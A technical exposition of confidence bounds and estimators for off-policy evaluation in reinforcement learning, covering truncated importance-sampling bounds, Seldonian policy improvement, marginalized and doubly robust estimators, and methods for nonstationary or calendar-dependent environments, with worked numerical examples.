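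The sample size is the number of episodes, not steps, because each state in an episode depends on the one before. Feng and colleagues point out that this makes the approach weak when a log consists of a few long episodes. If the log comes from several behaviour policies, for instance because the operator updated the system from time to time, the $X_i$ have different distributions but still have the same mean.

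Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound. If no $X_i$ can exceed $b$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$

$$\rho(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n X_i\;-\;b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}} .$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ and 1,000 episodes, the square root is 0.0387. If the largest possible weight is 4, the penalty is 0.155, so an average of 0.7 gives a lower bound of 0.545. If an episode has ten steps and the ratio at each step can be as high as 2, the largest possible weight is $2^{10}=1{,}024$ and the penalty is about 40. The same average then gives a lower bound of about −39, which is uninformative because performance can't be negative. Reducing the penalty to 0.155 again would take about 66 million episodes, $256^2$ times as many.

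The difference between the two policies matters as much as the length of the episode. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and $\pi$ chooses one of them with probability 0.6, no ratio exceeds 1.2. The largest ten-step weight is then 6.2 and the penalty is 0.24.

### Cutting off the tail

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the average and the range, and with importance weights most of the range consists of values that practically never occur. The empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil also uses the sample variance $V_X$:

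$$\rho(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n X_i-\sqrt{\frac{2V_X\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}}-\frac{7b\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)} .$$

The range $b$ is now divided by about $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$. In the ten-step example, this reduces the penalty for the range from 40 to 8.8, which is still far too large. An older inequality by Anderson depends on the largest observed value instead of $b$. However, it requires identically distributed samples, so the log must come from a single behaviour policy. It also tends to be looser than the Bernstein bound when the distribution has no long tail.

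Thomas and colleagues get rid of $b$ by truncation. They pick a threshold $c$ and replace every weighted return above it by $c$, so that $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$. With the same threshold for all episodes, their bound is

$$\rho(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i-\sqrt{\frac{2V_Y\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)} ,$$

where $V_Y$ is the sample variance of the truncated values. The proof is short. The $Y_i$ lie between 0 and $c$, so the Bernstein inequality applies to them with $c$ in place of $b$ and gives a lower bound on their mean. Truncation can only reduce a mean, so this number is also a lower bound on $\rho(\pi)$. The full theorem allows a separate threshold for each episode, which helps when several behaviour policies produced the log. The argument doesn't work for upper bounds, because the mean of the truncated values may be far below $\rho(\pi)$.

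A high threshold makes the last term large, while a low one lowers the mean too much. The threshold must not depend on the samples used to compute the bound, or the analyst would tend to pick one that gave a high bound because of noise in those samples. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a twentieth of the episodes to choose the threshold $c$ that they predict will give the highest bound, and compute the bound from the rest. They describe this scheme as ad hoc.

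They compared the four inequalities on the hill-climbing car, with 100,000 episodes and an average weighted return of 0.191.

| Inequality | What the penalty depends on | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible value and sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Observed values, including the largest | 0.055 |
| Truncated | Threshold and variance after truncation | 0.154 |

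The best threshold was around 100. At that value the last term of the bound costs only about 0.009. (The two negative figures imply a largest possible value of about 1.5 billion, somewhat less than the $10^{9.4}$ given in the paper.)

Truncation works here because the rare large weights contribute little to the mean, but it can't help when they contribute nearly all of it. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability for ten steps and $\pi$ always takes the same one. An episode then has weight 1,024 with probability 1/1,024 and weight 0 otherwise. Truncating the weights at 100 removes nine tenths of the mean. In 38% of logs with 1,000 episodes, every weight is zero, and no inequality can recover information about $\pi$ from such a log.

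### The advertising test

The advertising simulator gives a better idea of how much data the bound needs in practice. Thomas and colleagues ran each policy for a million simulated episodes and found that the old one earns an average of 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. From 2 million episodes logged under the old policy, the truncated inequality gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077 for the new one, just high enough to conclude that the new policy is better. A site with several hundred thousand visitors a day would collect that many episodes in perhaps a week. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million episodes.

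A guaranteed gain of less than 1% may not justify the cost of switching, so the researchers simulated another 3 million episodes under the old policy. This raised the bound to 0.0803. They then deployed the new policy in the simulator for a million episodes and computed the bound again. The paper gives the result as 0.81, evidently a misprint for 0.081, since the true value is 0.086. Each of these three bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. If an analyst keeps collecting data and recomputing until the bound is high enough, the chance that at least one of three bounds is wrong can reach 15%.

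Few other applications can supply millions of episodes, so Hanna and colleagues rule out the method for robotics and use the bootstrap instead.

### Proposing a policy and testing it

The bound covers only a policy fixed in advance, but improving a policy means searching through many. In their companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues separate the search from the test:

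1. They put a fifth of the episodes into a training set and the rest into a test set.
2. A search on the training set proposes a single candidate policy.
3. The test set supplies a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance.
4. If the bound reaches the minimum that the user has set, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in use.

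Thomas and various co-authors later called work of this kind "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. SPIN, Chandak and colleagues' method for changing environments, follows the same template.

The guarantee depends only on the test, so it holds for any search method. A bad search wastes the test data but doesn't make a bad policy more likely to pass. Thomas and colleagues propose a search that takes the test into account. It uses the training set to predict each policy's lower bound on a test set of the given size. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated performance.

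Using the same data for the search and the test would invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the algorithm tests two policies whose true performance is below the minimum. Each passes by mistake with probability up to $\alpha$, so the chance that at least one passes can reach $2\alpha$. With twenty such policies, $\alpha=0.05$ and independent errors, that chance can reach 64%. A real search compares far more than twenty policies and favours those that look good on the data by chance. A separate test set avoids the problem because the algorithm tests only one policy on it and chooses that policy without using the test data.

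With little data, the search tends to propose a policy that looks excellent on the training set and then fails the test. The companion paper reduces this overfitting by mixing the new policy with the old one. In an equal mixture, if the old policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the mixed policy takes it with probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The paper uses cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training set as a check, to set how far the mixture may move from the old policy. When the old policy produced the log, mixing also limits the importance weights. In this example, the ratio for that action can't exceed $0.7/0.4=1.75$.

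On the hill-climbing car task, the algorithm with the truncated bound never changed the policy when it had 50 episodes. It found safe improvements with 900 episodes, or with 400 when it used mixing.

The search and test can also be repeated, with each accepted policy collecting data for the next round. The error probabilities add up, so the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds is at most $k\alpha$. The 2015 paper gave this bound as $2\alpha$, an error that Thomas (2017) acknowledged in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. At $\alpha=0.05$, the correct bound is 50% for ten rounds and reaches 100% at twenty, where it no longer guarantees anything. Thomas leaves open whether the smaller bound $1-(1-\alpha)^k$, about 40% for ten rounds, also holds.

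Thomas and colleagues recommend in practice a version that keeps the old test data from round to round, even though this brings back some of the reuse problem. The first test's result determines which policy collects the next data. Those data influence the next candidate, which the algorithm then tests partly on data from the first test. Thomas and colleagues expected this effect to be small compared with the caution built into the truncated bound. In their simulations, where the permitted error rate was 5%, the algorithm accepted no bad policies in a small grid world or in the advertising problem, and its error rate for the car was below 0.6%. These results support their judgement for simulators with fixed rules.

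### A timetable that repeats

When the dynamics depend on the time step but follow the same schedule in every episode, each $X_i$ still has mean $\rho(\pi)$, because the transition probabilities cancel in the importance weights. The truncated inequality uses no other fact about the dynamics, so the bound remains valid without modification. The analyst doesn't need to know the schedule or even that one exists. The policies may also depend on the time step, in which case the action probabilities in the weights do too.

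Each episode has to start at the same point in the timetable, or at a random point drawn from the same distribution. If the early episodes in a log start at dawn and the later ones at noon, $\pi$ may perform differently in the two groups.

Many newer methods pool data from different time steps and don't have this property. For example, a log might record a commuter who leaves for the station immediately on half the days and 15 minutes later on the others. The reward is 1 for catching the train, which requires leaving immediately, and 0 for missing it. The policy $\pi$ always leaves immediately, so its performance is 1. Importance sampling gives the days with an immediate departure a weight of 2 and the others 0, so the average tends to $0.5\times2\times1=1$. A method that treats the station as a single state, whatever the time, pools all the logged arrivals there, half of which led to a reward.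 It therefore estimates the performance of $\pi$ as 0.5, and more data won't correct the error.

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) pools steps in this way to avoid multiplying ratios over a long episode. For each state and action, it estimates the ratio $\tau(s,a)$ of how often $\pi$ would visit the pair to how often the pair appears in the log. The performance of $\pi$ is then, up to a constant factor, the average of $\tau(s,a)\,r$ over the logged transitions. The method can estimate $\tau$ without knowing the behaviour policy, because it uses the condition that the discounted visits to each state under $\pi$ must equal the visits that start there plus those that arrive by a transition.

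Dai and colleagues compute an interval by giving the logged transitions unequal weights and recalculating the performance. The ends of the interval are the lowest and highest results among all weightings within a certain distance of equal weights, and this distance shrinks as the log grows. Finding them takes two optimisations, whereas a bootstrap would repeat the whole estimate for every resample. They prove that the probability that the interval contains the true value approaches $1-\alpha$ as the number of transitions increases. The proof assumes that the transitions are independent draws and that the chosen features can represent the values of $\pi$ accurately.

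The balance condition uses a single transition function for all time steps, so the guarantee does not cover the commuter's timetable. Feng and colleagues, whose finite-sample interval also assumes one transition function, point out that adding the time step to the state fixes this. But arrivals at 8:00 then provide no information about arrivals at 8:15, so each estimate is based on less data. A user who doesn't know that the time matters would also have no reason to add it to the state.

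### Estimating the state distribution step by step

Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, build the time step into the estimator from the start. They pool data across episodes but only within the same step. Let $\hat d_t(s)$ be the estimated probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$. For the first step, the log gives this probability directly, and for later steps the estimator computes it recursively:

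$$\hat d_t(s')=\sum_s \hat P_t(s'\mid s)\,\hat d_{t-1}(s).$$

The estimate $\hat P_t(s'\mid s)$ is a weighted average over all episodes that were in $s$ at step $t-1$, counting 1 for each episode that moved to $s'$ and 0 for the rest. Each episode's weight is the ratio $\pi/\beta$ for the single action taken at that step. A similar weighted average gives the expected reward $\hat r_t(s)$. The estimate of performance is $\sum_t\sum_s\hat d_t(s)\,\hat r_t(s)$.

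In the commuting example, the prompt days have weight 2 and make up half the log, so $\hat d$ for being at the station at the earlier time is $0.5\times2=1$. All arrivals at that time caught the train, so the estimated reward is 1. The estimator therefore gives the correct value of 1.

No weight is a product over the whole episode, so the error grows much more slowly with its length $H$. For a large enough log, and with the estimate clipped to the possible range, Xie and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most

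$$\frac{4}{n}\,\tau_a\tau_s\left(H\sigma^2+H^3R_{\max}^2\right).$$

Here $\tau_a$ is the largest ratio of action probabilities, $\tau_s$ is the largest ratio of state probabilities at any step, $R_{\max}$ is the largest expected reward, and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the reward. When $H$ doubles from 10 to 20, the $H^3$ term grows eightfold, while the largest trajectory weight grows about a thousandfold if per-step ratios can reach 2.

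The improvement depends on observing the state. If the state has to include the entire history of the episode, hardly any two episodes share a state. Jiang and Li, cited by Xie and colleagues, show that in that case no estimator can avoid exponential growth in general. At each step, the behaviour policy must also be able to reach every state that $\pi$ can reach at that step.

The theorem bounds the mean squared error. An analyst could derive a confidence interval from this bound, since a small mean squared error makes large errors unlikely. Computing the interval from the log would require a further assumption, however, because the bound contains $\tau_s$, which depends on the unknown transition functions. For a repeating timetable, the analyst can therefore choose between the truncated bound, which is valid without knowledge of the dynamics but wide for long episodes, and a more accurate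 estimate that has no ready-made confidence bound.

### Intervals from real and synthetic episodes

Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, try to narrow the interval with synthetic data. They fit a generative model to part of the log and use it to simulate episodes under $\pi$. Simulated episodes are cheap but may be wrong, so the researchers use the other part of the log to estimate the model's error. Their method DR-PPI, slightly simplified, computes

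$$\hat\rho(\pi)=\underbrace{\text{average simulated return}}_{\text{many episodes}}+\underbrace{\text{average of }\big(w_iG_i-\text{simulated return from the same start}\big)}_{\text{logged episodes}} .$$

It then swaps the two parts of the log, repeats the calculation and averages the results. If the model is wrong, its error appears with opposite signs in the two terms and cancels on average. The interval uses a normal approximation and is valid as the numbers of logged and simulated episodes grow. Mandyam and colleagues write their model with one fixed transition function, but the correction relies on ordinary trajectory weights. As with the truncated bound, a repeating timetable should therefore affect how good the simulation is, and so how wide the interval is, but not its asymptotic validity.

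They tested the method on inventory control, a sepsis simulator, a simulated running robot and hospital records of patients who received potassium. The table gives the lengths of nominal 95% intervals.

| Problem | True value | Importance sampling, bootstrap | The same with synthetic episodes added | DR-PPI | Share of DR-PPI intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −428.51 | 1,982 | 50 (missed) | 1,918 | 96% |
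| Sepsis | −0.56 | 1.48 | 0.007 (missed) | 1.19 | 96% |
| Robot | 1,975.75 | 272 | 142 (missed) | 282 | 96% |
| Potassium | 0.746 | 1.09 | 0.007 (missed) | 1.19 | 98% |

Adding synthetic episodes without a correction produced very short intervals that missed the true value in all four problems. DR-PPI corrected this but improved little on importance sampling without synthetic data. Its intervals were 3% shorter for inventory control, 20% shorter for sepsis, and slightly longer for the other two problems. In three of the four problems, including both medical ones, its intervals were longer than the true value's distance from zero. The coverage rates come from 50 repetitions, or 25 for the robot, which is too few to distinguish 95% coverage from 90%.

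Mandyam and colleagues advise using the narrower of the DR-PPI and bootstrap intervals, and leave a rigorous rule for choosing between them to future work. This has the same problem as reusing data in a policy search. If each interval misses the true value 5% of the time, the narrower one can miss it up to 10% of the time.

The theory also doesn't cover capping the largest weights, which the researchers sometimes do at about $\sqrt n$ without accounting for the resulting bias. Capping is harmless in the bound of Thomas and colleagues because the returns are non-negative and the bound is one-sided. In the sepsis problem, where the value of the policy is negative, capping the weights of episodes with negative returns makes the policy look better than it is. The theory also assumes the behaviour policy is known, but hospital records don't contain its probabilities. In the inventory problem,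 where each of eleven actions had a true probability of about 0.09, coverage began to fall once the assumed probabilities of most actions were wrong by 0.01.

A second method, CP-Gen, produces intervals for patients or episodes that start in one particular state. It uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of a band from the prediction errors on held-out data. The theorem guarantees that the band contains the difference between a real and a simulated return with probability close to $1-\alpha$. However, the performance from a given state is a mean, and a band that contains most individual differences can miss their mean. If 98% of the differences are 0 and 2% are 100, the central 95% band is the single point 0, but the mean difference is 2. In the tests, the intervals contained the true value in 92% to 98% of repetitions.

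*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) applies conformal prediction to infinite-horizon processes. It gives a region for the individual return from a new starting state, which is closer to what a single patient would want to know than a bound on average performance. Its off-policy guarantee is asymptotic, and coverage falls below the nominal level when the estimates of the importance weights or of the return distribution are poor.

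A more accurate estimator does not always give better confidence intervals. For problems with only one decision per episode, *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) reports a new estimator with a smaller error than weighted importance sampling in many settings. The estimator's bias carries over to its bootstrap intervals, and their coverage, or how often they contain the true value, deteriorates faster than the estimator's accuracy as conditions get harder. For methods that model values as a linear function of features, *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila and Krishnamurthy, 2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a log contains enough relevant data, a property also called coverage. The paper proves a finite-sample error bound for a standard algorithm using a new measure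 that reduces to known ones under stronger assumptions.

### When the episodes differ

If the rules change between episodes, the weighted returns have different means. If the returns are independent, Hoeffding's inequality and the truncated bound with a common threshold still hold, but they bound only the average performance over past episodes.

For the treatment that loses 0.01 a day, this average was 0.745 over thirty days, while the performance on day 31 will be 0.59. Suppose the log has 1,000 episodes spread evenly over the thirty days and the largest weight is 4. Hoeffding's penalty is then 0.155, so the lower bound is typically about 0.59. It therefore exceeds the performance on day 31 in about half of all logs, although its nominal failure rate is 5%. More data makes this error more likely. With 4,000 episodes, the penalty falls to 0.077, the typical bound rises to 0.67, and the bound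 is too high for day 31 in more than 99% of logs.

Estimators that pool transitions across episodes can get a policy's average over past episodes wrong. Suppose route A leads to a station on even days, route B leads there on odd days, and trains run from the station only on even days. A traveller who always takes route A catches a train on half the days. If the log contains both routes equally often, the step-by-step estimator of Xie and colleagues estimates a 0.5 chance that route A reaches the station and a 0.5 chance that a traveller who arrives there catches a train, then multiplies them to get 0.25. Trajectory weights keep each day's events together and give the correct average, 0.5.

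Thomas and colleagues acknowledge in the companion paper that their guarantees are only approximate if the process is not exactly stationary. They add that the error from treating the average weighted return as normally distributed may then be minor compared with the error from nonstationarity. They also mention that advertising companies often retrain their policies daily to keep up with change.

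Using only recent data reduces the error but loosens the bound. Over its last five days, the treatment averages 0.62, much closer to the true day-31 value of 0.59. But those days contain only a sixth of the 4,000 episodes, so the penalty rises from 0.077 to 0.19 and the typical bound drops to 0.43. This bound is below the true value only because the penalty happens to be larger than the remaining drift of 0.03.

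## Changes that happen at known times

How much old data an analyst can safely use depends on when the dynamics last changed, and in many applications that date is known. A bus company publishes a timetable that starts on 1 September, a shop changes its prices on the first of the month, and a video service expects different viewing habits every Sunday. These changes make the dynamics differ between episodes, unlike a schedule that repeats in full in every episode.

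### What data each case needs

If the analyst knows the new rules completely, the policy's performance can be computed. For episodes with several steps, the backward recursion for time-indexed values does this. Much of the work on scheduled change concerns contextual bandits, which are decision problems with one step per episode. The state is then called the context, and the action has no effect on the next context. With $P(s)$ for the probability of context $s$ and $r_k(s,a)$ for the reward in period $k$, the performance is

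$$J_k(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}P(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,r_k(s,a).$$

Here $k$ numbers the periods between changes, and each period can contain many episodes.

An analyst who knows $r_k$ but not $P$ can estimate the expected reward of $\pi$ by averaging $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r_k(s,a)$ over the contexts in an old log. This requires no importance weights or support condition, because the reward of every action is known. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 1,000 contexts, Hoeffding's penalty at 95% confidence is 0.039, compared with 0.155 when weights can reach 4. The contexts must have the same distribution in the new period as in the old log.

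However, announcements rarely contain all the rules. A price list gives the income from each sale but not how many customers will buy. Sometimes only the mix of customers is unknown, and a given customer responds as before. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* (2020) covers this case by combining logged rewards with contexts from the new period, without needing new rewards. The method doesn't work for kinds of customers who never appear in the old log.

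An analyst who knows only the date of a change needs some rewards from the period after it. If the change recurs at regular calendar times, the analyst can instead use rewards from earlier occurrences, provided that the next occurrence resembles the earlier ones.

### A short window or all the data

Suppose a shop changed its prices on 1 May and has 2,000 observations from April and 20 from May. The product recommendation policy being evaluated was worth 0.60 per visitor in April and is worth 0.52 in May. The weighted rewards have a standard deviation of 0.8 in both months.

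| Data used | Bias | Standard error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| May only | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| April and May | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Pooling the two months more than halves the typical error, but it makes the confidence interval unreliable. The usual 95% interval is about 0.60 ± 0.035, and it contains the true value of 0.52 in fewer than 1% of samples.

In *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) describe two common compromises. A sliding window uses only data from the current period and the $B$ periods before it, while exponential decay gives older data less weight. The best window length depends on how fast the environment changes, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

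*Combining Experimental and Historical Data for Policy Evaluation* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) instead computes one estimate from each source and weights them to minimise the mean squared error of the combination. In the shop example, the best weight on April is about 0.83, and the typical error falls slightly, to 0.075. But this weight depends on the bias of 0.08, which the analyst would have to estimate from 20 noisy observations. Li and colleagues also propose a more robust, pessimistic version and test their methods on data from a ridesharing company. A low mean squared error doesn't make the interval valid. Even with the best weight, the combined estimate is 0.066 too high on average, and a standard 95% interval around it contains the true value only about half the time.

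### Predicting from old data and correcting with new data

Liu and colleagues avoid this bias by using the old data only to make a prediction. They fit a model $\hat r(s,a)$ of the reward to the old periods and then measure its errors on the new period's data. With $w_i=\pi(a_i\mid s_i)/\beta(a_i\mid s_i)$ for the importance weight of each of the $n$ new observations, the estimate is

$$\hat J_k=\sum_{s,a}P(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat r(s,a)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(s_i,a_i)\big).$$

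In the shop, the April data predict 0.60. If the weighted errors on the 20 observations from May average −0.08, the estimate is $0.60-0.08=0.52$.

The model's errors cancel on average between the two terms, as in the method of Mandyam and colleagues. The estimate is therefore unbiased however inaccurate the model is, as long as the analyst fitted it without the new data.

The interval is narrower when the old data predict the new data well. If the weighted errors in predicting May from April have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval is about $0.52\pm0.09$. If their standard deviation is 0.8, the interval is about $0.52\pm0.35$, no narrower than without the old data.

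The first term requires an average over contexts. A service with a list of all its users can compute this average exactly. Otherwise, the analyst can average over the contexts in the new data, which gives the standard doubly robust estimator. The analyst can also use the contexts in the old data, but only if the distribution of contexts has not changed. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the old contexts worked about as well as the full list and slightly better than the new contexts alone.

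A misleading model can be worse than no model. Suppose the reward for B in the earlier two-action example falls from 2 to 1, which lowers the true performance of $\pi$ from 1.6 to 1.

| Action | Probability in the log | Weight | Old prediction | New reward | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −3 |

The weighted errors average −0.6, so the estimate is correct on average, at $1.6-0.6=1$. But using the old model makes the estimate noisier, because the weighted errors have a variance of 1.44, compared with 1 for ordinary importance sampling on the new data.

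### Refitting the old prediction

To reduce this problem, Liu and colleagues let the new data adjust the old model before the correction. They replace $\hat r(s,a)$ with $\theta_0+\theta_1\hat r(s,a)$ and choose the two coefficients by weighted least squares on the new data:

$$(\hat\theta_0,\hat\theta_1)=\arg\min_{\theta_0,\theta_1}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\big(r_i-\theta_0-\theta_1\hat r(s_i,a_i)\big)^2 .$$

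The result is the regression-assisted doubly robust estimator. In the example, the fit gives $\hat\theta_0=1$ and $\hat\theta_1=0$, so the estimator discards the outdated model and predicts a reward of 1 for both actions. It has no error left because a straight line can match any two rewards. With dozens of actions, two coefficients can rescale the old predictions but can't reorder them. The fit also needs at least one B in the new data, and a sample of 20 has none about 1% of the time.

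Several familiar estimators are special cases. Setting $\theta_0=\theta_1=0$ gives ordinary importance sampling, and setting $\theta_0=0$ and $\theta_1=1$ gives the plain correction above. Fitting only $\theta_0$, with $\theta_1=0$, gives weighted importance sampling.

The refitted version has a small bias because the same observations determine the coefficients and the errors. Liu and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The standard error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the bias becomes negligible in large samples.

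Their confidence interval is

$$\hat J_k\pm z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{\hat V},\qquad \hat V=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(w_i\big(r_i-\hat\theta_0-\hat\theta_1\hat r(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 at 95% confidence. (The paper's formula for $\hat V$ has a second term, which is zero because the fit includes a constant.) The interval is only asymptotically valid as the number of new observations grows, and 20 observations are too few to rely on it. The fit also makes the errors in a small sample look smaller than they would be on fresh data.

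The theory has these further assumptions:

- The rules stay fixed within the current period, and the new observations are independent draws from it.
- The sets of contexts and actions stay the same.
- The behaviour policy gives every action a positive probability, and rewards and predictions are bounded.
- The new data vary enough to determine both coefficients.

The main proofs also assume that the set of contexts is finite and each reward is a fixed number, though an appendix discusses how to relax this.

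### Tests on recommendations and on longer episodes

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two recommendation problems. The first used a YouTube classification dataset with 31,703 contexts and 47 actions, and the researchers made the rewards follow noisy sine waves. The second used MovieLens film ratings, with 1,923 active users and 24 periods of 60 days. The actions were 19 genres, and the reward was a user's average rating for the genre in that period. In each period, a random policy collected a sample whose size was either a tenth of the number of contexts or the full number, which was about 192 or 1,923 observations for MovieLens.

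Unlike the sliding-window estimators, the two methods that correct a prediction were not sensitive to the window length. The refitted version had a lower error than importance sampling on the new data alone, even with only one old period. It also did better than the plain correction, mainly when the window and sample were small.

The interval results support the argument about bias. With the larger samples, the 95% intervals reached their intended coverage for both correction methods and for importance sampling on the current period alone. The refitted version's intervals were the narrowest of the three. Sliding-window intervals had poor coverage, and on MovieLens, including a single old period made them invalid. The researchers did not show coverage for the smaller samples, where the large-sample approximation is most doubtful.

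The theorems are for contextual bandits. For MDPs, Liu and colleagues treat a whole trajectory as one observation. They predict the value of the start state with a model fitted to old episodes, then correct the prediction using new episodes and the usual product of action ratios. The correction should therefore remain valid if the transitions have changed, but long episodes are still a problem. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) had already extended the doubly robust estimator to MDPs with fixed rules.

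The MDP test used a binary tree in which the agent makes ten choices between left and right. The rewards followed sine waves, the transitions stayed fixed, and a random policy generated ten episodes per period. The refitted estimator generally had the lowest error, and its one-sided intervals reached the intended coverage. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single small simulator, and ten episodes are very few for an interval that relies on large samples.

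### Evaluating next Sunday with past Sundays

The correction requires data from the new period, so it can't evaluate a policy for a period that hasn't started. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, address this problem for contextual bandits whose rewards partly repeat with the calendar, using the "Off-Policy Estimator for the Future Value" (OPFV).

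Let $t$ be the date and time of an observation and $t'$ the future time of interest. The analyst chooses a time feature $\phi(t)$, such as the day of the week or the season. The expected reward $q(s,t,a)$ can then be written as

$$q(s,t,a)=g(s,\phi(t),a)+h(s,t,a),$$

where $g$ is the part that the time feature explains and $h$ is the rest. Any reward function can be split in this way, so the equation assumes nothing by itself.

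OPFV also starts with a prediction, from a model $\hat f(s,t,a)$ fitted to the log, but it measures the model's errors on past observations with the same time feature as $t'$. For a policy that does not depend on the date, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{t'}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\frac{\mathbb 1\{\phi(t_i)=\phi(t')\}}{p(\phi(t'))}\,w_i\big(r_i-\hat f(s_i,t_i,a_i)\big)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat f(s_i,t',a)\right].$$

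The indicator $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 if the two times share the feature and 0 otherwise, and $p(\phi(t'))$ is the probability of that feature in the log. If $t'$ is next Sunday and a seventh of the log comes from Sundays, each Sunday observation gets an extra weight of 7 and all others get 0. Suppose the model predicts 0.60 for next Sunday and its weighted errors on past Sundays average −0.08. The estimate is again 0.52, but it now relies on the model's average error being the same next Sunday as on past Sundays.

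The paper's bias formula makes this precise. When the distribution of contexts does not change, the bias is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(q(s,t,a)-q(s,t',a)\big)-\big(\hat f(s,t,a)-\hat f(s,t',a)\big)\,\Big|\,\phi(t)=\phi(t')\Big],$$

with actions drawn from $\pi$. The first difference is how much the reward on past Sundays differs from the reward next Sunday, and the second is the model's prediction of that difference. The estimate is unbiased if the model predicts these differences correctly. A model that is 0.2 too high on every Sunday does no harm, because its error cancels.

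A trend that the model doesn't predict biases the estimate. Suppose the policy's performance on Sundays rises by 0.01 a week, the log covers ten Sundays equally, and the model predicts no change between Sundays. The logged Sundays are on average 5.5 weeks before the next one, so the estimate for that Sunday is 0.055 too low, however many people visit each Sunday. Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge that the residual part $h$ can't be estimated accurately for a future time without data from that time or strong assumptions.

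The estimator requires the usual support condition for actions, and the log must include times with the same time feature value as $t'$. If the contexts also vary with the calendar, an extended version applies a similar weight to them. This version is unbiased only if the variation in contexts that its time feature doesn't explain is the same at all times with the same feature value.

A finer time feature usually lowers the bias and raises the variance. Separating hours as well as weekdays makes the matched observations more alike but leaves only about one observation in 168 to match. Shimizu and colleagues choose among candidate features by adding the estimated variance to the squared estimated bias. They estimate the bias by comparison with the finest candidate. This comparison can't reveal a trend that affects every candidate equally, because even the finest weekly feature can only match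 next Sunday evening with earlier Sunday evenings.

OPFV gives a point estimate without a confidence interval. Its variance can be estimated, but an interval based on that variance would ignore the bias. Shimizu and colleagues note that no estimator can be made to converge to the future value when the log has no data from the future.

An analyst who assumes that all Sundays follow exactly the same rules can also get an interval by treating the past Sundays as an ordinary stationary log. The bounds for independent episodes then apply, including in MDPs, but the smaller sample makes them looser. If 143 of 1,000 episodes come from Sundays and weights can reach 4, Hoeffding's penalty rises from 0.155 to 0.41.

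### How well the seasonal tests represent the future

In the main simulation, the log covers one year and the target times lie in the next. The year has eight seasons, there are ten actions, and the default log has 1,000 observations, or about 125 per season. OPFV's estimates tracked the differences between seasons, while estimators that ignored time gave similar values for every season. A method that forecasts from the trend in past performance made large errors in the first two seasons. When the seasonal part contributed 20% or less of the reward, all methods performed about equally.

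Giving the trend-forecasting method the same seasonal feature as OPFV closed roughly half the gap in mean squared error, so about half of OPFV's advantage came from its choice of time feature. The forecasting method's bias fell to about the level of OPFV's, but its variance remained higher because it evaluates each period separately.

The simulation favours the method because its residual part $h$, which is meant to represent change that the seasons don't explain, depends only on the day of the week. Weekdays recur too, so the second year contains no trend or break that was missing from the first. A real one-year log would also contain each season only once, so the analyst could not tell a seasonal effect from a one-off event in that season.

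A test on real data used logs from the video app Kuaishou. It measured how well the method learns a new policy, so it didn't directly test how accurately the method evaluates policies. The training data ran from 5 July to 4 August 2020 and the test data from 5 August to 5 September. The actions were 100 videos, and the reward was the time a user spent watching a video divided by its length, which can exceed 1 if the user watches it repeatedly. Rewards tended to be high on Sundays and low on Mondays in both periods.

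The policy learned with a tuned time feature had an average estimated value of 1.67, and the policy that used the day of the week without tuning had 1.60. The best competing method, a regression that ignores time, reached 1.48. These averages come from ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.63 for the tuned version and 0.31 for the regression. If the runs are independent, the difference of 0.19 between these two methods is smaller than its standard error of about 0.22, so the evidence for an improvement is weak.

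### An unannounced change and a first December

Suppose the shop's rules change again on 11 May without the analyst's knowledge, and the policy's performance drops from 0.52 to 0.20. If half of the observations from May come from before the drop, the method of Liu and colleagues estimates 0.36. With enough data, its interval narrows around 0.36 and excludes the current value of 0.20. An unannounced change in April might make the April model worse and widen the interval, but the correction would still be unbiased. The analyst therefore needs the date of the latest change but not the dates of earlier ones.

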